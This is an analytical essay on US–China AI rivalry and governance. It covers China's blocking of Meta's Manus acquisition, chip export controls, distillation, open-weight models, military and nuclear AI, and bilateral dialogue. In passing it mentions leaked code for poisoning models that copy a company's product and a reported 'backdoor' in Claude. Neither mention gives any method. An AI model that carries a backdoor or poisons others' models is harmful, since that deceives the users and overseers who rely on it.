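Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. Its developers wrote the early code in Beijing and Wuhan, and the company later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta bought the company for $2 billion in December 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Meta planned to keep the service running and bring Manus's roughly 100 employees into its own AI organisation.

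On 27 April 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus in a one-line statement, according to Michigan Public's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The parties had to undo a purchase that had closed four months earlier, according to O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta had already integrated the business. The authorities had reportedly also barred two co-founders from leaving China. IBA's *The Meta-Manus deal* describes the order as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under security review rules that took effect in 2021.

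Zhang reports that officials treated some of the software's abilities, especially in recognising meaning, as key technology that needed approval before export. The published order, however, refers to the "Manus project", and Chambers notes that it does not specify which companies, data, people or technologies the project includes. A Singapore address evidently did not protect the company, and other Chinese founders cannot tell from the order what would protect theirs.

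Commentators close to the Chinese government defended the decision in terms similar to Sullivan's. In Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*, they complain that some countries stretch the definition of a threat to hold back other countries' AI industries. They also say that China remains open to foreign investment and that the case merely clarifies where the boundary lies. Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* that the planning agency denied ever telling Chinese technology firms to refuse foreign money.

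Zhao's framework could easily cover this case, since he defines geotechnology as concerning all major powers. But every restriction he describes in the 2024 columns was imposed by the United States or its allies. When he discusses Chinese measures, as in his May 2026 *China Daily* column, he presents them as defences against American pressure. He also complains in June 2024 that American policy treats too many things as matters of security (泛安全化). Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, makes almost the same point about Beijing in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), saying the order shows China is prepared to "securitise the AI space".

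Zhao could still call the order defensive to some extent. American firms have far more capital, and if they bought every promising Chinese start-up, China would lose the people it needs to get round the chip controls. American politicians had also objected to American investment in Manus, so both governments disliked the tie. But in this deal Beijing was keeping its own technology and engineers from a competitor, the same practice Zhao criticises in American export controls, while the United States was withholding nothing from China.

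Beijing has since made the approach permanent with new rules that give regulators more power to stop technology leaving through foreign deals, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*. In October 2026, Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* ("Manus raises $500 million after acquisition turmoil; founder Xiao Hong's exit ban lifted") reported that Manus, independent again, had raised more than $500 million. Talks valued the company at about $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid, according to TMTPost's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法* ("Manus is independent again, and the agent war has changed").

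### Chip sales and the technology gap

Trump's decision to allow H200 sales is the clearest evidence against Zhao's prediction of ever more obstacles. Fudan University cites a Reuters report from May 2026 that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each. A government determined to reverse Chinese progress would not allow the sale of several hundred thousand H200s, even though the chip is not Nvidia's best product.

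Under the terms of the sales, the US government receives a share of the revenue and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. These terms are also hard to reconcile with the American case for narrow controls, because a payment to the Treasury would not reduce any military danger the chips pose.

By late May Nvidia had delivered none of the chips. Trump said that China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own, while the Fudan analysis blames the American terms more. Both explanations are probably right. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that April, Lohn (2026) also described China as restricting chip purchases. Chinese suppliers already had more than 41 percent of domestic AI chip shipments in 2025. Zhao had urged China to make its own development sustainable, and China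 is now confident enough to turn down some of the chips Washington will let it buy.

The gap in AI models has not widened either. At the workshop that Dohmen summarised in 2024, estimates of the American lead ranged from six to twenty-four months. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put it at "only a matter of months". According to the Fudan analysis, the best American model in March was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Such votes are a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks, and the United States still has about 23 times as much private AI investment as China. The gap might also be smaller without the controls. Zhang's judgement that the controls have had mixed results seems right, because they raised Chinese firms' costs and limited their access to the best hardware, but also gave them a strong reason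 to build substitutes.

### Distillation and open-weight models

American officials give distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as another explanation for China's progress. Before the May 2026 summit, the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, principally in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American systems. In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In the headline of its editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), China Daily had already accused Washington of blaming China while distilling Chinese models.

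The dispute is mostly about how much distillation matters. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in talks as a standard technique. It is one, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits better with the engineering that Chinese firms have published and with their growing use of domestic chips.

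Distillation also shows a limit of the controls that Zhao expected in 2024. The ENFORCE Act dealt with exports of AI systems, but a company can distil a model with only a large number of its answers. American developers have therefore begun to defend themselves. Lohn told the commission that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product. The White House memorandum called for more intelligence-sharing between the government and AI firms, the sort of cooperation one would expect from Zhao's technology-security complex.

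Meanwhile, Chinese companies have been giving away strong models. In mid-2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. According to a report carried by Fudan University, K3 revived a fierce debate in Washington about the security risks of such models. In early December K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

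American companies use these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users and recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work. The Trump administration has reportedly considered banning them altogether. Zhao's inference from Sullivan was about the United States withholding technology from China, with little hint that Washington would soon worry about American firms' dependence on Chinese AI. He did write in 2024, however, that technology alliances try to reduce a competitor's market share.

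## His proposals on AI dialogue, military AI and global governance

Zhao has written much less about the dangers of AI than about the rivalry over it. He discusses them most in his June 2024 *Global Times* column, where he calls AI a "double-edged sword" that brings growth and great risks. He relies on two Americans to describe the risks of advanced AI. Elon Musk warned of "profound risks" and predicted that new models would surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025 and that full artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2029. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, worried that an AI disaster would be hard to detect in advance.

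Neither man is an AI safety researcher, and Musk owns an AI company. Zhao doesn't explain how an advanced system might do harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Each of these dangers needs a different remedy, so his warnings are a weak basis for policy.

### The Pentagon and the arms race

Zhao writes that the United States is at the forefront of weaponising AI and that the Pentagon has become the driver of an AI arms race. His main example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. According to Zhao, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, disclosed that it used Maven to locate targets in Yemen, Iraq and Syria. He names Palantir, Amazon, Microsoft and the satellite company Maxar as the main developers.

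Zhao somewhat misleadingly presents Maven as part of a push for autonomous weapons. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of America's military AI on China–US strategic stability"), describe it as a way to analyse large amounts of video and identify targets faster. Software like this helps people find targets, but people still decide whether to strike.

His other example is a new generation of uncrewed combat aircraft, each costing a quarter to a third as much as an F-35 fighter. Zhao writes that the Pentagon hoped to produce more than 1,000 of them before 2028. The Air Force's plan was slower, with the first aircraft in service by about 2028 and the larger fleet later.

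Zhao's examples show that the United States is bringing AI into its armed forces quickly, but he leaves out the Chinese army, so they can't establish that the Pentagon drives the race. Ding and Jiang also blame Washington but are more open about China. They quote the Communist Party's 2022 congress report, which called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat forces, and advise China to use AI to improve its own weapons.

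Zhao ends the column by calling for boundaries and rules on technological competition, so that the two countries don't both lose when a new technology gets out of control. He does not propose specific rules.

### The Shanghai Forum proposal

Two years later, Zhao offered something closer to a plan in remarks to the Shanghai Forum. The source is a three-paragraph summary published on 6 May 2026 by Fudan University, which hosted the forum. Zhao suggested sorting AI activity into basic research, commercial applications and sensitive military uses. He said the two countries should then proceed in a "gradual, pragmatic, and modular manner". Modular dialogue means dividing talks into separate topics, so that the countries can make progress on one without first agreeing on the others.

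He also makes three practical suggestions:

- The governments should consider resuming official consultations on AI.
- They should communicate and coordinate more on biosecurity and on AI in nuclear command and control, meaning the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to launch.
- They should jointly supply more AI-related "global public goods" to developing countries.

The summary gives no rules for any of the three categories. It also omits who would decide where a project belongs, which agencies would take part, and whether chip controls would be on the agenda. Zhao's "gradual" approach can't simply mean starting with easier topics such as research and leaving military matters until last, because the two topics he singles out, nuclear command and biosecurity, are among the most sensitive.

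The categories blur for open-weight biology models. If a university trains a model on protein and DNA sequences to study how proteins work, and publishes it for anyone to download, that is basic research. The same model becomes a commercial application when a drug company uses it to look for new medicines, and a sensitive military one when an army laboratory uses it to prepare defences against biological weapons. The category therefore depends on the user, whom the university can't control after publication. Use by a terrorist group fits none of the categories, although such groups are presumably a large part of the reason to discuss biosecurity.

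Governments would therefore have to act before release, by testing what a model can do rather than asking about its purpose. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, suggests joint research on whether "kill switches" or digital fingerprints could work for open models. He also notes that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding new ways to break into computers, have military or intelligence value that neither government is likely to give up. Agreement may be easier on biology than on hacking, because both countries have already renounced biological weapons by treaty.

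In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, offers a better way to sort the agenda. She takes three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as lost jobs. The biology model belongs under misuse whoever built it, and Xiao expects misuse to be the most promising area for early cooperation. Unlike Zhao's military category, however, her scheme has no place for harm that a government does on purpose.

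### The official talks

The consultations that Zhao wanted to resume had taken place only once, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024). That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) describes this as a consensus on a principle, which is more accurate than Werbach's description of it as a signed agreement. The two governments announced the consensus in their separate accounts of the meeting. Official talks on AI risks then lapsed.

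A week after Fudan published Zhao's remarks, Xi and Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). There is no evidence that either government got the idea from Zhao. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that other Chinese experts had made similar proposals months earlier. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for reviving the official talks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February.

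The new dialogue was slow to begin. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but at the end of August Xiao was still waiting for the first official conversation in more than two years. In September the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the two sides also proposed a system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security.

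Trump and Xi approved the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

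The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The scope of the agreement is unclear because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a single strike by one of the uncrewed aircraft that worried Zhao in 2024, but the second might not.

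The governments have done the first thing Zhao asked for and made some progress on military AI. Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, a goal that overlaps with biosecurity. But reports of the summits mention no separate biosecurity talks, no sorting of AI into three categories and no joint programme for developing countries. The most concrete result is the incident channel, which does not appear in the summary of Zhao's remarks. Xiao proposed a similar channel on 12 May.

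### Whether modular talks can work

Recent events support Zhao's case for handling topics separately. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi still reached their understanding on military AI. If every topic had to wait for agreement on chips, there would probably be no AI dialogue.

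But either government can cancel one set of talks to punish the other for something unrelated. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions to test the détente, and Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. She also describes how distrust has spread to AI security. Washington has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported a "backdoor" in it.

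The United States and China share many worries about AI. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, studied 44 policy and company documents from both countries in their original languages. They marked each passage on AI risks or governance, then graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was at least moderate for every major risk except privacy, and strong on the need to give users information about AI systems.

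This is encouraging, but the team collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked an important American source, Biden's executive order on AI. Zhao told the Shanghai Forum that American policy had shifted from governing risk to accelerating innovation. He was largely right when he spoke, though Trump partly reversed that shift in June 2026 with an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. The overlap on transparency also concerns ordinary products more than weapons, which suggests that talks would be easiest on commercial AI rather than on Zhao's chosen topics, nuclear command and biosecurity.

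### Nuclear command and the problem of verification

Zhao does not explain in his summary how AI might affect nuclear command. Ding and Jiang, the latter also at Fudan, explain this using the idea of strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms.

AI could increase the incentive to strike first by helping the United States find the missile launchers and submarines that China would need to retaliate. It could also lead commanders to rely too much on software in a crisis. Ding and Jiang cite a Carnegie Mellon team, working with the American military, that cut the time for a decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The software could easily be wrong, because developers have little data on nuclear crises to train it on and an enemy could feed it false radar signals. Each side's improvements also give the other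 a reason to build more weapons.

The promise of human control only partly addresses this. Ding and Jiang mention the Israeli targeting system Lavender, whose operators reported doing little beyond approving its output. An officer who accepts every recommendation within seconds is formally in control but adds little protection.

It would also be very hard to check whether either country keeps its promise. Inspectors can count missile launchers and account for nuclear material, but military AI consists largely of software, which an army can run in ordinary data centres and update often. Even inspectors with full access might not understand how a system would behave in a crisis.

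Sun Chenghao, who works with Xiao at Tsinghua, is more cautious than Zhao, citing verification and mistrust. He thinks the two countries should build on the principle of human control rather than rush into substantive military talks, for instance by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. They could also break nuclear decision-making into steps and look for the risks in each. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so the two sides would need to agree on which uses are off limits. He sees much more room for cooperation on civilian AI.

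Sun is probably right about anything that needs inspection. But Zhao asks only for "communication and coordination", some of which would be useful without inspection. Each government could tell the other which nuclear tasks it keeps away from AI, or warn it that a faulty system has caused an alarm. These messages could help even if neither government believed everything it heard, because both have a strong interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack.

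Many supporters of official talks also have doubts about them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wanted AI on the agenda in Beijing but called the scepticism of former American officials and others appropriate. The two governments also use the same words differently. Both spoke of "strategic stability" after the May summit, but according to Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Washington was using the phrase to promote deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. Here the phrase describes the whole relationship, so agreeing on it doesn't commit either side to anything about nuclear weapons.

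### Global rules and developing countries

Zhao's main complaint about global AI governance is that Western countries build "democratic values" into the rules. He makes the same complaint about standards bodies. In his February 2024 column, he also cites the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which the Biden administration launched through its Summit for Democracy. He sees it as a sign that technological competition has become tied to ideology.

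He has a point, because countries outside such groups have no say in rules that may limit what they can buy. But he doesn't say what values the rules should follow instead, and he ignores the abuses that the initiative was meant to prevent. Werbach notes that the Chinese government has used AI to enforce its policies toward the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. Democratic values also did not always divide the two countries. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and that China co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on AI in 2024.

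The complaint is also out of date. Werbach writes that the second Trump administration has stopped seeking shared commitments to responsible AI and mainly wants the world to run American models on American chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed all global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Zhao may have noticed the change, since the summary of his 2026 remarks no longer mentions democratic values.

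It emphasises developing countries instead, but gives no examples of the public goods they would receive. Sun's list is more useful and includes climate monitoring, early warning of disease, smart agriculture and the digitalisation of basic education. Some of these would be public goods in the economist's sense. For example, many countries can use a free flood-forecasting model at once without leaving less for the others. A data centre is different, because its capacity is limited and its owner can cut customers off.

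China is already making such an offer without the United States. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Jiang (2026) in *WAICO落地后，推动全球南方人工智能合作还需打通三个堵点* ("After WAICO's launch, three obstacles to AI cooperation in the Global South"). Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Zhao mentions neither WAICO nor the United Nations in his two 2024 columns or in the forum summary, so it is unclear which body he would want to run a joint programme.

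Joint supply is probably the least realistic part of his proposal. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Each government also has an interest in taking credit for what it gives. A small project such as flood forecasting might still be possible, since neither would give up an advantage by sharing it. Zhao's colleague Cai Cuihong adds a condition missing from his summary, that global AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. If Washington and Beijing designed a programme on their own, they would be treating developing countries only as recipients.
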